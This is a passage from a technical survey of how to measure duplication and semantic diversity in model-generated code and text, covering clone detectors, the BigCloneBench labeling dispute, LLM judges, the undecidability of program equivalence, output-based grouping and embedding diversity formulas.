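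Chains can also form even when every link is correct. If NiCad allows 15% of lines to differ, it will link the original sum to a version that starts with `total = 1`, since only one line in seven has changed. It will also link that version to the factorial function, which differs from that version in one other line. The sum and the factorial then share a group, even though 29% of their lines differ and NiCad would not match them directly. Developers can avoid this by requiring each new member to match every program already in the group, though this also splits some true groups. They can also check by hand any link whose removal would break a large group in two.

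### A check of 331,000 model-written programs

Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) ran the largest clone check on generated code described here. For *How secure is AI-generated Code*, they collected 331,000 C programs from nine models to study security flaws in the code. Each prompt combined one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "relaxed" or "mathematical". This gave 20,000 possible prompts, with about 17 programs for each on average. They used NiCad to check whether repeated prompts had produced repeated programs, counting programs as repeats if they differed by no more than 10%.

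| Model | Programs | Type 1 | Up to Type 2 | Up to Type 3 (10% limit) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon2-11B | 12,000 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0.30% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78,000 | 118 | 301 | 1,756 | 2.25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40,000 | 0 | 24 | 1,075 | 2.69% |
| Falcon-180B | 72,000 | 42 | 363 | 3,464 | 4.81% |
| Llama2-13B | 20,000 | 165 | 607 | 2,214 | 11.07% |
| Gemma-7B | 47,000 | 657 | 3,229 | 10,199 | 21.70% |

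The table shows six of the nine models. Across all nine, Tihanyi and colleagues removed 20,469 programs, or 6.18% of the total, including 283 clones between programs by different models. Only 998 of the removed programs were Type 1 clones. GPT-4o-mini produced no Type 1 clones in 40,000 programs, so exact hashing would have found nothing to remove from its output.

The rates for different models are not strictly comparable, because a larger set of programs has more chances to contain matches. Set size cannot explain the whole ranking, though, because Llama2-13B had nearly five times the clone rate of GPT-3.5-turbo with about a quarter as many programs.

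Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that the data set is diverse, but NiCad could not detect Type 4 clones, or Type 3 clones with larger changes. The programs average 86 lines, so two versions that differ in ten lines would usually both stay in the data set. The 200 topics also average about 1,650 programs each, and a "romantic" file handler may well do the same thing as a "happy" one. The 6.18% is therefore better read as the rate of near-copying than as the share of programs that do the same thing. The strict limit suited the researchers' purpose, since a small edit can introduce or remove a security flaw.

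More recent evidence suggests that models do repeat existing code in new words. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 617 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in the open-source project crewAI. It used embeddings to compare each new function with the project's existing functions, and scored each pull request by its closest match. The average score was 0.287 for requests from AI agents and 0.153 for those from people.

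Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents write more Type 4 clones. The score isn't enough to show that, because functions with similar embeddings can behave differently and nobody ran these functions. The score is also a maximum, so it tends to rise with the number of functions in a request. The finding comes from one project, but it is a reason to want a detector that can find Type 4 clones.

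### The dispute over BigCloneBench

Researchers have mostly measured accuracy on one data set, BigCloneBench, so it is hard to say how well any detector finds semantic clones. BigCloneBench has more than 8 million Java clone pairs. About 95% of these share less than half of their text, and many researchers have treated these pairs as semantic clones. On such data, trained detectors often score above 0.9 on F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

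Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul trace the problem to how the pairs were made. BigCloneBench's creators chose 43 tasks, such as "Copy File", and searched open-source projects for methods (functions, in Java) that might perform them. Human judges then looked at each method on its own and decided whether it performed the task. A method could qualify even if it also did unrelated things. For instance, one method that uploads a file to a server counts as "Copy File". A program then paired up all the methods judged to perform the same task and declared each pair to be clones. For "Copy File", this turned 3,090 methods into almost 4.8 million pairs, and nobody checked the pairs themselves.

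Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul drew 406 low-similarity pairs at random from within the 43 tasks, and each judged every pair independently. They counted a pair as a true clone only if both methods had the same main purpose. After discussing their 42 disagreements, they accepted 27 of the 406 pairs as true clones. Weighting the results by how common each task is, they estimated that about 93.9% of low-similarity pairs in BigCloneBench are mislabeled. Counting all 42 disagreements as true clones lowers the estimate to 84.4%.

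These figures depend on the definition of a clone. Someone who counts any shared subtask would accept many more of the pairs. But even that definition would not justify all the labels, because both reviewers found that 219 of the 779 methods in the sample did not perform the named task. Two methods labelled "Transpose a Matrix" calculate the distances between points and generate a random graph.

The criticism also does not apply to Types 1 to 3. BigCloneBench was built to test how many textual clones a tool finds and was not intended for semantic clones.

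On a balanced version of BigCloneBench, the best F1 scores of seven embedding models ranged from 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.87 to 1.00 on six other data sets. This gap alone could mean that BigCloneBench is harder, as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul acknowledge, but together with the manual check it suggests that incorrect labels lowered the scores.

Bad labels distort reported accuracy in both directions. They can make a poor detector look good. The full data set has so few non-clones that answering "clone" every time gives an F1 of 0.98. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also cite earlier work in which a simple model did well just by matching the names in the code. But a good detector loses points whenever it correctly rejects a pair mislabeled as a clone. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that the problem could affect the results of 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed.

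### Language models as judges

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested five language models with four prompts on code pairs from BigCloneBench and CodeNet, matching the two sets of pairs for textual similarity. CodeNet is a collection of solutions to programming problems, in which two accepted solutions to the same problem count as clones.

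OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had the best result on CodeNet, with an F1 of 0.943. It found 89% of the clones and made no false matches among 700 non-clones. On BigCloneBench, its F1 was 0.52 lower on average across the prompts. Among clones with less than 20% similarity, its best recall was 0.900 on CodeNet and 0.007 on BigCloneBench, or one pair in 140.

Wrong labels seem to explain much of the gap better than Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that contest solutions are easier for models than ordinary open-source software. The average drop was largest, at 0.44, with the prompt that asked whether the programs solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs. Vaguer prompts about clones led to drops of 0.17 to 0.26. If most of the supposed clones do different things, a stricter question should lead a good judge to reject more of them. The weakest model on CodeNet, Llama 3.1, also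 had the smallest drop.

Non-clones in CodeNet solve different problems, so the CodeNet result comes from an easier test than sorting a data set of variations on one problem would be. Scores also depend heavily on the prompt. The small open model Mistral scored 0.934 with one prompt and 0.474 with another, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.376 and 0.832 with the same two.

When the researchers repeated a question, most models gave the same answer at least 90% of the time, but Llama 3.1 had changed at least 40% of its answers by the fifth attempt. Liang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v3 reversed 76% of its verdicts when they questioned them within the same conversation.

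### Unfamiliar functions and model-written code

A synthetic data set contains many functions that a trained detector has never seen. The usual tests don't measure how well detectors handle such functions, because they split the pairs at random, so a detector may be trained on some Fibonacci programs and tested on others. Kitsios and colleagues tested the three trained detectors on functions that were absent from their training data. Across three such tests, F1 fell by an average of 31 points from the originally reported scores of 94 to 98.

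In one test, the three detectors were trained on BigCloneBench and then judged pairs of answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. Half of the pairs were clones. The detectors were right on 49% to 51% of the pairs, no better than chance. Their F1 scores were about 65, while answering "clone" every time would score 67.

Some of this failure may come from BigCloneBench's labels rather than the new functions. The training method also matters. When Kitsios and colleagues trained CodeBERT to move clones closer together and push non-clones apart, its accuracy on the Stack Overflow pairs rose from 50% to 85%, but the same change barely helped CodeGrid.

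General language models lost only about 3 points when the examples in their prompt came from a different function than the pair being judged. Their F1 scores on unseen functions were still only 59 to 68 with the standard prompt. These scores depend on BigCloneBench's labels, so they may understate the models' performance.

There is less evidence on model-written code. *Assessing the Code Clone Detection Capability of Large Language Models* (Zhang and Saber, 2024) tested GPT-4 on pairs labelled as low-similarity clones in BigCloneBench and in GPTCloneBench, a set that GPT-3.5 generated. GPT-4 classified 23% of the human-written pairs and 77% of the model-written pairs as clones. Zhang and Saber suggest that GPT models are better at recognising their own clones. But if only 6% to 16% of BigCloneBench's low-similarity pairs are true clones, the 23% doesn't indicate poor recall. They also didn't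 test any non-clones, so the 77% could partly reflect a tendency to classify pairs as clones whether or not they are.

Trained detectors may have the opposite problem. Zhang and Saber cite two studies, one with a recall of 0.94 on Type 4 clones from BigCloneBench and the other with a recall of 0.45 on GPTCloneBench. The studies used different detectors, so the gap is only weak evidence that methods developed on human code miss more clones in generated code.

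*Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (Sannini, Salzano et al., 2026) measured errors on both clones and non-clones. The researchers selected 385 pairs of functions in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, that had similar comments but different code. Two of the researchers checked the pairs by hand and accepted 59% as Type 4 clones, allowing for differences such as extra safety checks. When asked directly, GPT-4o called only 43 of the pairs clones.

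Sannini and colleagues then had GPT-4o write a summary of each function and used three embedding models to compare the summaries. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match.

| Embedding model | True clones recognised | Non-clones recognised |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 31% | 84% |
| BERT base | 85% | 28% |
| CodeBERT base | 93% | 0% |

CodeBERT found the most clones, but only because it gave nearly every pair a high score. Neither of the other two models separated clones from non-clones well. MiniLM flagged 31% of the clones and 16% of the non-clones as clones, a gap of 15 points, while BERT flagged 85% and 72%, a gap of 13 points. The two seem to differ mainly in how strict the 0.8 threshold is for each.

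The wording of the summaries also affected the similarity scores. In a second set of 153 pairs, BERT scored 109 above the threshold when GPT-4o summarised freely and 150 when every summary followed a fixed template, because the shared format made different functions look alike.

The choice of embedding model could decide the result of a diversity estimate. At these error rates, MiniLM would label about 25% of the 385 pairs as duplicates, BERT 80% and CodeBERT 96%. The researchers found 59% by hand.

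## Deciding whether two programs or texts mean the same

The three embedding models disagreed partly because they compared descriptions of the functions instead of what the functions do. Two programs are semantically equivalent exactly when they give the same output for every input. No procedure can check this for every pair of programs, so there is no general way to count the distinct programs in a data set.

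### Why no procedure can check every pair

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of another program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When D is run on its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is "stops" and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

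Now take any program M and compare these two functions:

```python
def run_then_zero(x):
    M()
    return 0

def zero(x):
    return 0
```

Suppose one function ignores its input, runs a program M, and then returns 0, while a second function ignores its input and returns 0 immediately. The two are equivalent if M stops, but not if M runs forever, because then the first function never returns anything. A procedure that decided equivalence for every pair of programs would therefore also decide whether any program M stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

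*Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this difficulty extends beyond simple functions like `zero` to any program with at least two different outputs. For any such program, one can write a second program whose equivalence to the original depends on whether some third program stops.

Discarding programs that run for too long doesn't help either. Let `q(t)` run M for *t* steps and return 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This function always finishes, but it is equivalent to `zero` exactly when M runs forever.

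These results rule out a method that works for all pairs, but we can still prove whether some particular pairs are equivalent. For example, pairing up the numbers from 1 to *n* proved that the summing loop and the formula agree for every positive *n*. A checker can also be right every time it gives an answer, if it sometimes answers "don't know".

### Restricted languages and symbolic execution

Equivalence is decidable for programs in a sufficiently simple language. Basic regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, are one example. The star in a pattern means "repeat any number of times, including zero", so `a(ba)*` and `(ab)*a` both match "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on. An algorithm can convert each pattern into a machine with finitely many states and compare the machines. A developer with a million generated patterns could find every semantic duplicate this way, although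 complicated patterns can take a very long time to compare.

In some restricted languages, a few tests can prove that two programs are equivalent. Suppose every program in a set computes a polynomial of degree two or less, such as *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most two inputs, so any two programs in the set that agree on three inputs must be equivalent.

Equivalence is also decidable in principle when the programs always stop and have finitely many possible inputs, since one can compare their outputs on every input. Ten yes-or-no inputs give only 1,024 cases, but sixty give more than a billion billion. No known method avoids this growth for every pair of programs.

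Symbolic execution covers many inputs by running a program on a symbol that stands for any value. Whenever the program branches, the tool follows each branch and records the condition that leads there. With input *n*, the summing loop has a separate path for each number of iterations. It runs zero times if *n* ≤ 0, with result 0, once if *n* = 1, with result 1, twice if *n* = 2, with result 3, and so on. The formula has a single path, with result *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

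The tool then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy given conditions, to look for any *n* ≤ 0 where *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is not 0. The solver will find a value such as −3, for which the formula returns 3, without anyone having to think of testing a negative number. But the loop has a separate path for every positive *n*, so the tool can't check them all. If it stops after ten rounds, it has checked every *n* up to 10 but none above.

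*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) uses a bounded check of this kind to group model-written programs. One task is to count the passengers over 60 from 15-character records in which the 12th and 13th characters give the age. The method puts three correct programs in one group, although they go through the records in slightly different ways. Three incorrect programs by another model differ only in which characters of the passenger's phone number they read as the age, and the method puts each in its own group. A clone detector that ignores fixed values would have treated these three as copies.

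The check can also separate equivalent programs, because it compares the variables along each path as well as the final output. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) objects that replacing a loop with recursion (a function that calls itself) changes the intermediate steps even if every output stays the same. By the same reasoning, the check would separate the summing loop from the formula even on positive numbers.

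### What tests can prove

Testing is simpler because it only requires running both programs on the same inputs. A single differing output proves that the programs are not equivalent, but matching outputs prove only that they agree on the inputs tried, unless the language is as restricted as the polynomials above. For example, the loop and the formula would match in a thousand tests with positive numbers, yet they disagree at *n* = −3.

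Ravuri and Amarasinghe give the probability that random tests miss a difference. If two programs differ on a share δ of the inputs, they will agree on all of *m* random tests with probability

*P* = (1 − δ)^*m*

Two programs that give different outputs on 1% of inputs have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of giving the same output on all of 100 random tests. It takes 299 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

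Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that a few hundred tests are enough because most real defects affect a sizeable share of inputs. Many mistakes do, but random tests can still miss rare special cases. For example, a leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 is wrong for three years in every 400, such as 1900. It has a 47% chance of matching a correct function on 100 random years, though testing 1900 alone would expose the error.

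The share δ also depends on how the tester chooses inputs. The loop and the formula differ on about half of the whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, but on none of those from 1 to 1,000. The person who defines the task therefore has to decide whether negative numbers are legitimate inputs, because the two programs are duplicates only if they are not.

Weak tests miss some differences between programs and put distinct programs in the same group, so a collection looks less diverse than it is. Adding a test input can split a group but never merge two.

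### Counting programs by their outputs

To count programs by behaviour, a developer runs them all on the same inputs, lists each program's outputs, and groups programs with identical lists. For 10,000 programs and 100 inputs, this takes a million runs, while a detector that checks every pair makes about 50 million comparisons. Grouping by output also avoids the chains that caused trouble for clone detectors, because each program has only one list and so cannot link two groups whose lists differ.

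The method needs programs that accept the same kind of input, such as solutions to one task. Each program must also give the same output every time it runs on the same input, and the tester must be able to see any side effects, such as changes to a file.

Comparing outputs also requires a rule for when two of them count as equal. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) treats decimal numbers as equal if they are very close and treats all errors as the same. Some tasks also require ignoring order. For example, if a task asks for the positions of certain items in a list, [3, 4] and [4, 3] are both good answers.

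In ProbeGen, a language model reads the code of two programs and writes inputs on which their outputs might differ. ProbeGen runs both programs on these inputs and returns the outputs to the model, which writes new inputs if the outputs match. Because ProbeGen runs the programs, any difference it finds is real. A second prompt then has a model judge whether the difference matters, since two programs may differ only on meaningless inputs, such as a negative number of students.

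Some differences are hard to classify. One task is to count how often a string appears in a text, ignoring case. ProbeGen found two solutions that behave differently on the Greek letters "ΣΣ". One converts the whole string to lower case and gets "σς", because Greek uses a special form of sigma at the end of a word. The other converts each letter separately and gets "σσ". Allamanis and Yin suggest that the difference might not matter in a student exercise but could matter in software for international use.

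Allamanis and Yin tested ProbeGen on about 10,000 model-written solutions to the tasks in LBPP, a Python benchmark with a reference solution and a set of tests for each task. ProbeGen flagged an important difference from the reference in 24.3% of the solutions that passed the tests. The researchers checked a sample of these differences by hand and accepted 77.1% of them, which lowers the estimate to 18.7%. By that estimate, nearly one in five solutions that the tests would group with the reference behave differently from it.

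The rate may be lower in ordinary synthetic data, because the researchers wanted varied mistakes and told the models to act as, for example, a "careless" or "incompetent" programmer. But ProbeGen also missed some differences, finding no important one in about 11% of the solutions that the benchmark's own tests rejected. Without the step that removes unimportant differences, the 24.3% would have been about 43%.

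To group many programs, ProbeGen starts with all of them in one group. It picks two at random from the largest group, looks for an input on which their outputs differ, runs every program on that input, and splits any group whose programs give different outputs. Allamanis and Yin repeat this ten times. Each new input targets a group that may still contain programs that behave differently, so it is likely to reveal more differences than another random input would.

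Grouping programs by output also shows that wrong programs can be duplicates. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) took six programs per problem from each of two small models and looked at problems with at least three wrong answers. For 31% of these problems with one model and 49% with the other, at least five of the six programs made the same mistake and gave identical outputs on every test. When three programs came from each model, this fell to 6%. Errors therefore do not always make a set of programs look more diverse, and the programs in a large group may all be wrong.

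### Effective semantic diversity

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, turn this kind of grouping into a score that ignores invalid programs. They call it effective semantic diversity. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input. Two valid programs are equivalent if their lists of outputs are identical. For *K* programs written in response to one prompt, the simpler version of the score is

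Div_fixed = (number of different output lists among the valid programs) / *K*

Suppose a model writes ten functions that take a list of whole numbers. Four return the sum, two return the largest number, one returns the average, and three do not run.

| Programs | Output for [5] | Output for [4, 4] | Output for [3, 1, 2] | Output for [] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 programs: sum | 5 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 programs: largest | 5 | 4 | 3 | error |
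| 1 program: average | 5 | 4 | 2 | error |
| 3 programs: do not run | error | error | error | error |

With only the first two inputs, the programs that return the largest number and the average give the same outputs, so there are two groups and the score is 2/10, or 0.2. The third input separates them and raises the score to 0.3. Adding the empty list lowers it to 0.1, because three of the programs now cause errors and only the four sums remain valid.

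As the example shows, missing an edge case can raise the diversity score, because a weak set of tests may let in programs that a stronger set would exclude. Shypula and colleagues note that a missed edge case can only lower their measure of diversity, but this is true only of the grouping, not of the whole score.

The second version of the score looks at pairs. It gives each pair a distance *d* of 0 or 1 and takes the average:

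Div_pair = (sum of *d* over all pairs) / (*K*(*K* − 1)/2)

A pair gets 1 if both programs are valid and their outputs differ. It gets 0 if both are invalid or if both are valid and equivalent. The ten programs form 45 pairs. On the first three inputs, 14 of these pairs consist of valid programs with different outputs, so the score is 14/45, or 0.31.

The formula as printed also gives 1 to a pair of one valid and one invalid program. Counting these 21 pairs would raise the score to 0.78. It would also let a failed program increase measured diversity. Ten identical working programs would score 0, but if one of them broke, the score would rise to 0.2. The researchers' version for stories gives such a pair 0, which fits the stated aim better.

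### Preference tuning and diversity

Ordinary programming tasks are of little use for comparing the semantic diversity of models' programs, because all correct solutions to the same task behave alike. Shypula and colleagues therefore took 108 contest problems and removed the goal, leaving only a description of the input, an example and the function name. A model can then write any function that accepts such input. Each model wrote 32 programs per task, or 3,456 in total.

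The researchers compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with models that had further training. Some of these had only learned to imitate example answers, while others were also preference-tuned, meaning that developers had adjusted them towards preferred answers. The comparisons used Llama models and their variants, always within the same family.

Preference-tuned models had higher effective semantic diversity than base models, and 0.77 standard deviations higher than models trained only to imitate examples. In the second comparison, their diversity was lower on three other measures, by 0.83 standard deviations for wording, 1.30 for code structure and 1.86 for embeddings. A developer who relied on any of those three would have concluded that preference tuning reduces diversity.

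Preference-tuned models came out ahead of the imitators overall because they produced so many more valid programs. Among valid programs alone, they generally produced more duplicates than the imitators did.

When a developer can generate only a fixed number of programs, the preference-tuned model yields more distinct working ones. But it may be the worse choice if the developer can keep generating and discarding invalid programs until a million valid ones remain, because the rate of duplicates among valid programs then matters more.

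Model size involves a similar tradeoff. For the same number of programs, larger models produced somewhat more diverse output, but small ones, down to about 500 million parameters, produced more distinct programs relative to their size. The comparison covers only 32 programs per prompt, and a small model might stop producing new programs sooner over thousands of attempts. Shypula and colleagues recommend testing this.

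*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports a newer, related test on the Olmo 3 models. It measured the drop in embedding diversity between the base model and a later version, first across all 16 outputs per prompt and then across only the correct ones. A drop among correct outputs cannot come from removing errors. Among these outputs, less than 10% of the drop remained on HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, and 38% remained on MBPP. For mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and for IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about their form, 83% did.

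These results support the view that some of the diversity lost in later training consists of mistakes, and that correct outputs also become more alike. They do not replicate the count by behaviour, because correct solutions to a HumanEval task all do the same thing and differ only in how the code is written.

### Entailment between texts

Prose has no outputs to compare, so researchers often use entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Maya bought four apples" entails "Maya bought some apples", but the second doesn't entail the first. Two texts count as equivalent if each entails the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses this test to group a model's answers to a question. It applies the test with an entailment model, which is a neural network trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another.

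Entailment in both directions is stricter than what people usually mean by a paraphrase. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports that, in one collection of sentence pairs, 64% of the pairs that annotators called paraphrases also entailed each other. Another 28% had entailment in only one direction, and annotators found none in the remaining 8%. In one pair with no entailment, one sentence was about getting something and the other was about having a higher chance of getting it. A developer who required entailment in both directions would keep over a third of these paraphrases as distinct texts.

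Mutual entailment can be too loose a test for mathematics. "7 is a prime number" and "2 + 2 = 4" are both always true, so by the strict definition each entails the other, though a pupil learns different things from them. The test is also hard to apply to word problems, because they end in a question, and a question is neither true nor false. A developer can instead compare the problems together with their solutions, but then has to decide whether the same answer reached by different arithmetic counts as a match.

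Meaning also depends on context. "Seven" and "She has seven apples" are equivalent as answers to the problem about Maya, but without the problem, the first could be about anything. In conversational data, "Yes, do that" may appear thousands of times with a different meaning each time. A comparison therefore has to include any context a reader needs to interpret the text, such as the question or the earlier turns.

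### Judging equivalence with a language model

A general language model can take context into account and follow whatever definition of equivalence the developer gives it, but the definition has to be explicit. *EquiBench* (2025) tests whether models can recognise equivalent programs. One of its prompts defines two C programs as equivalent only if they have the same internal state at all corresponding points, whereas many other prompts require only the same outputs. A judge could correctly give opposite answers about the loop and the formula under these two definitions.

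Entailment models cannot replace such a judge for code. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five language models each write 11 answers to each of more than 1,700 problems in Python, Java and SQL. They grouped the answers to each problem once with an entailment model and once by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two pieces of code would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs.

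For Python and SQL, the entailment model put all 11 answers in a single group for over 80% of the problems. The functional comparison produced from 1 to 11 groups for Python. A single group can be right when a model solves nearly everything, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with 91% of the Python problems. But GPT-4o-mini solved only 51% of them and 21% of the SQL problems, and its wrong answers often differed from one another. An audit using the entailment model would have reported almost no diversity in either case.

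When the code was run to check the functional judge, all members gave identical outputs in 96.1% of the Python groups with more than one member. However, the judge also separated 10.3% of the programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro whose outputs matched, and 17.9% of those by GPT-4o-mini. Some of these separations may be correct, since the tests could have missed a difference, so the percentages are upper limits on how often the judge wrongly separated programs. For SQL, the upper limits were 42% to 45%.

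Bouchard and colleagues consider wrong separations the safer error because they want to detect when a model is unsure, and extra groups make the model look less sure. For a diversity audit, wrong separations are the more misleading error because each one counts a program as distinct when it isn't.

Stories have no exact standard of equivalence at all, so Shypula and colleagues used a graded score. GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality *V* of each story and the similarity Sim of each pair, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance between two stories *g* and *h* was

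*d* = *V*(*g*) × *V*(*h*) × (1 − Sim(*g*, *h*))

On 100 writing prompts, preference-tuned models again scored higher than models trained only to imitate examples, although the judge rated their stories as more similar to one another before the weighting by quality. This result depends on how the formula weighs quality against difference. Two polished stories with quality 0.9 and similarity 0.6 have a distance of 0.32, while two weaker but less similar stories, with quality 0.5 and similarity 0.2, have a distance of 0.20. A judge that rates polished prose highly will therefore raise the diversity score of a model that writes it.

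### When similar texts do not form groups

Counting groups requires a relation that is transitive: if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Exact sameness of meaning has this property, but similarity does not, as these five sentences show:

1. Nearly all the students passed.
2. The great majority of the students passed.
3. Most of the students passed.
4. More than half of the students passed.
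5. About half of the students passed.

A lenient judge might accept each of the five sentences as a paraphrase of the next, but nobody would accept the first as a paraphrase of the last. If the judge matches only neighbouring sentences, linking all the matches, as a clone detector does, puts all five in one group.

Bouchard and colleagues compare each new answer with the first member of each group. If the sentences arrive in numerical order, this method produces three groups: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 alone. If they arrive in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, it produces two groups: 1, 2 and 3 in one, and 4 and 5 in the other. The number of distinct sentences is thus one, two or three, although the judgements about every pair are the same.

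*Semantic Uncertainty* acknowledges that its matching is not strictly transitive, so the groups are not unique, but reports that this rarely causes a noticeable problem because most cases are clear cut. Clear-cut cases are more likely among brief answers to factual questions than among a million explanations of photosynthesis, where partial overlap is common. Programs can have the same problem if the tester treats nearly equal decimal numbers as equal, because a series of tiny differences can add up to a large one. Rounding every output to a fixed number of digits restores transitivity, though it separates a few nearly equal numbers on either side of a rounding boundary.

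Averages over pairs, such as Div_pair, avoid the problem because they never assign texts to groups. The five sentences form ten pairs, of which four match and six do not, whatever the order. The result still depends on the judge's standard.

### Equal behaviour and teaching value

Even a perfect test of equivalence would not show which programs to delete. On positive numbers, the summing loop and the formula are semantic duplicates, but a model can learn how to accumulate a total from the loop and a fact about numbers from the formula. Both may be worth keeping if the purpose is to teach programming, though they should count once when measuring how many different tasks a data set covers. The value of the second program also depends on what the model has already learned.

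Developers can measure the variety among programs that solve the same problem by comparing their algorithms. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) did this for 1,000 contest problems, with 50 attempts at each problem from each of 24 models. They trained an embedding model on language models' judgements about which solutions use different algorithms, then calculated the Vendi score, a diversity measure that can be interpreted as the effective number of distinct items. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average, while those of the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, about a third as much.

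The human score is hard to read as a literal count of algorithms, because the typical problem had about 25 human solutions and few contest problems have 14 different algorithms. The embedding model's results matched the language models' classifications of the algorithms only moderately, so they may also reflect coding style, which varies more among many human authors than within one model's output.

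A separate comparison using labels such as "simulation" or "bitmasking" still shows a gap between model and human solutions. For each problem, the researchers chose two human solutions that differed in approach. Where the two used different general strategies, ten ordinary attempts by the model Gemma 4 31B covered both strategies in 28.2% of problems. This rose to 60.8% when the prompt asked each time for a solution unlike the earlier ones. Ten other human solutions covered both in 70.0%. So the model could use many of the less common approaches but seldom did unless prompted to vary its solutions.

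Training experiments suggest that such variety is useful. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) kept a set of programming problems fixed and trained models on one, two or five correct solutions to each. Models trained on two or five solutions had better average results on new problems than models trained on one. Five solutions also mean five times as many examples, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

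*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) trained a model on five of its own solutions per problem, each written with the earlier ones in view. After training, the average structural distance between the model's working solutions on the HumanEval+ benchmark rose from 0.072 to 0.264, on a scale from 0 to 1. All of these solutions passed the same tests, so counting them by behaviour would not have shown the change.

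With a fixed amount of training data, every additional solution takes the place of another problem. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) tested this in mathematics with 300 training examples in total and one to five solutions per problem. Choosing solutions for their diversity worked better than choosing them at random when the model had several attempts at each test problem. Choosing both diverse problems and diverse solutions worked best, though with 16 attempts it beat the next-best method by just under one percentage point.

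## Measuring the spread of meaning with embeddings

Embeddings let a developer measure diversity without deciding which texts are duplicates, as sorting texts into groups would require. Each pair of texts gets a distance, usually one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and a formula combines all the distances in a data set into a single score. Several other choices by the developer still affect that score.

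### Choices that come before the formula

Developers have to choose which part of each example to embed. Synthetic examples often combine a question, a solution and a label, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, advise measuring only the parts whose variety affects the trained model. For a film review classifier, that means embedding the review but not the label "positive" or "negative". For the problem about Maya's apples, a developer who wants varied reasoning might embed the solution, since the question is mostly about apples.

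Most embedding models cut off text beyond a fixed limit, so two long documents with the same opening can get the same embedding even if the rest differs. The software described in *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting long texts into chunks and combining the chunks' embeddings.

The embedding model also has to capture the kind of difference the developer cares about. *emb-diversity* compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding trained to capture meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With one trained to capture style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The models' essays were about as varied in content as the people's but far more uniform in style, and a developer would need both embeddings to see this.

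A small test can show whether an embedding suits arithmetic problems. It compares Maya's problem with a rewording that has the same sum and with a version in nearly the same words that calls for subtraction. If the rewording is further from the original than the subtraction problem is, scores based on that embedding will rise more for synonyms than for new reasoning.

The sample size also needs to be the same for each data set. Some scores are sums, so they grow with the number of texts. Averages can shift too. For example, the average distance from a text to its nearest neighbour tends to fall as more texts from the same source fill the gaps. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) notes that the Vendi score also depends on the sample, so it measures the score on progressively larger samples. The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of texts at random from each data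 set, repeat this several times and compare the average scores.

Two scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of text, embedding model, distance metric and sample size. When the data consists of replies to many prompts, it also helps to compute a score for each prompt and then average the scores, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) does. Otherwise a varied list of prompts can make repetitive replies look diverse.

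### Six formulas

Suppose there are *n* texts, with distance *d*ᵢⱼ and similarity *s*ᵢⱼ = 1 − *d*ᵢⱼ between texts *i* and *j*. Mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs:

MPD = (sum of *d*ᵢⱼ over all pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

It is the distance to expect between two texts drawn at random.

Chamfer distance uses only each text's nearest neighbour:

Chamfer = (1/*n*) Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ *d*ᵢⱼ

A low value means that most texts have a close match somewhere in the set.

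Minimum spanning tree length, also called MST dispersion, is the smallest total length of *n* − 1 lines that connect all *n* texts, directly or through other texts. An exact duplicate adds nothing to this length, while a text on a remote topic adds a long line.

Graph entropy first converts each text's distances into shares of their total, then measures how even the shares are:

*f*ᵢⱼ = *d*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *d*ᵢₖ

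Graph entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ log *f*ᵢⱼ

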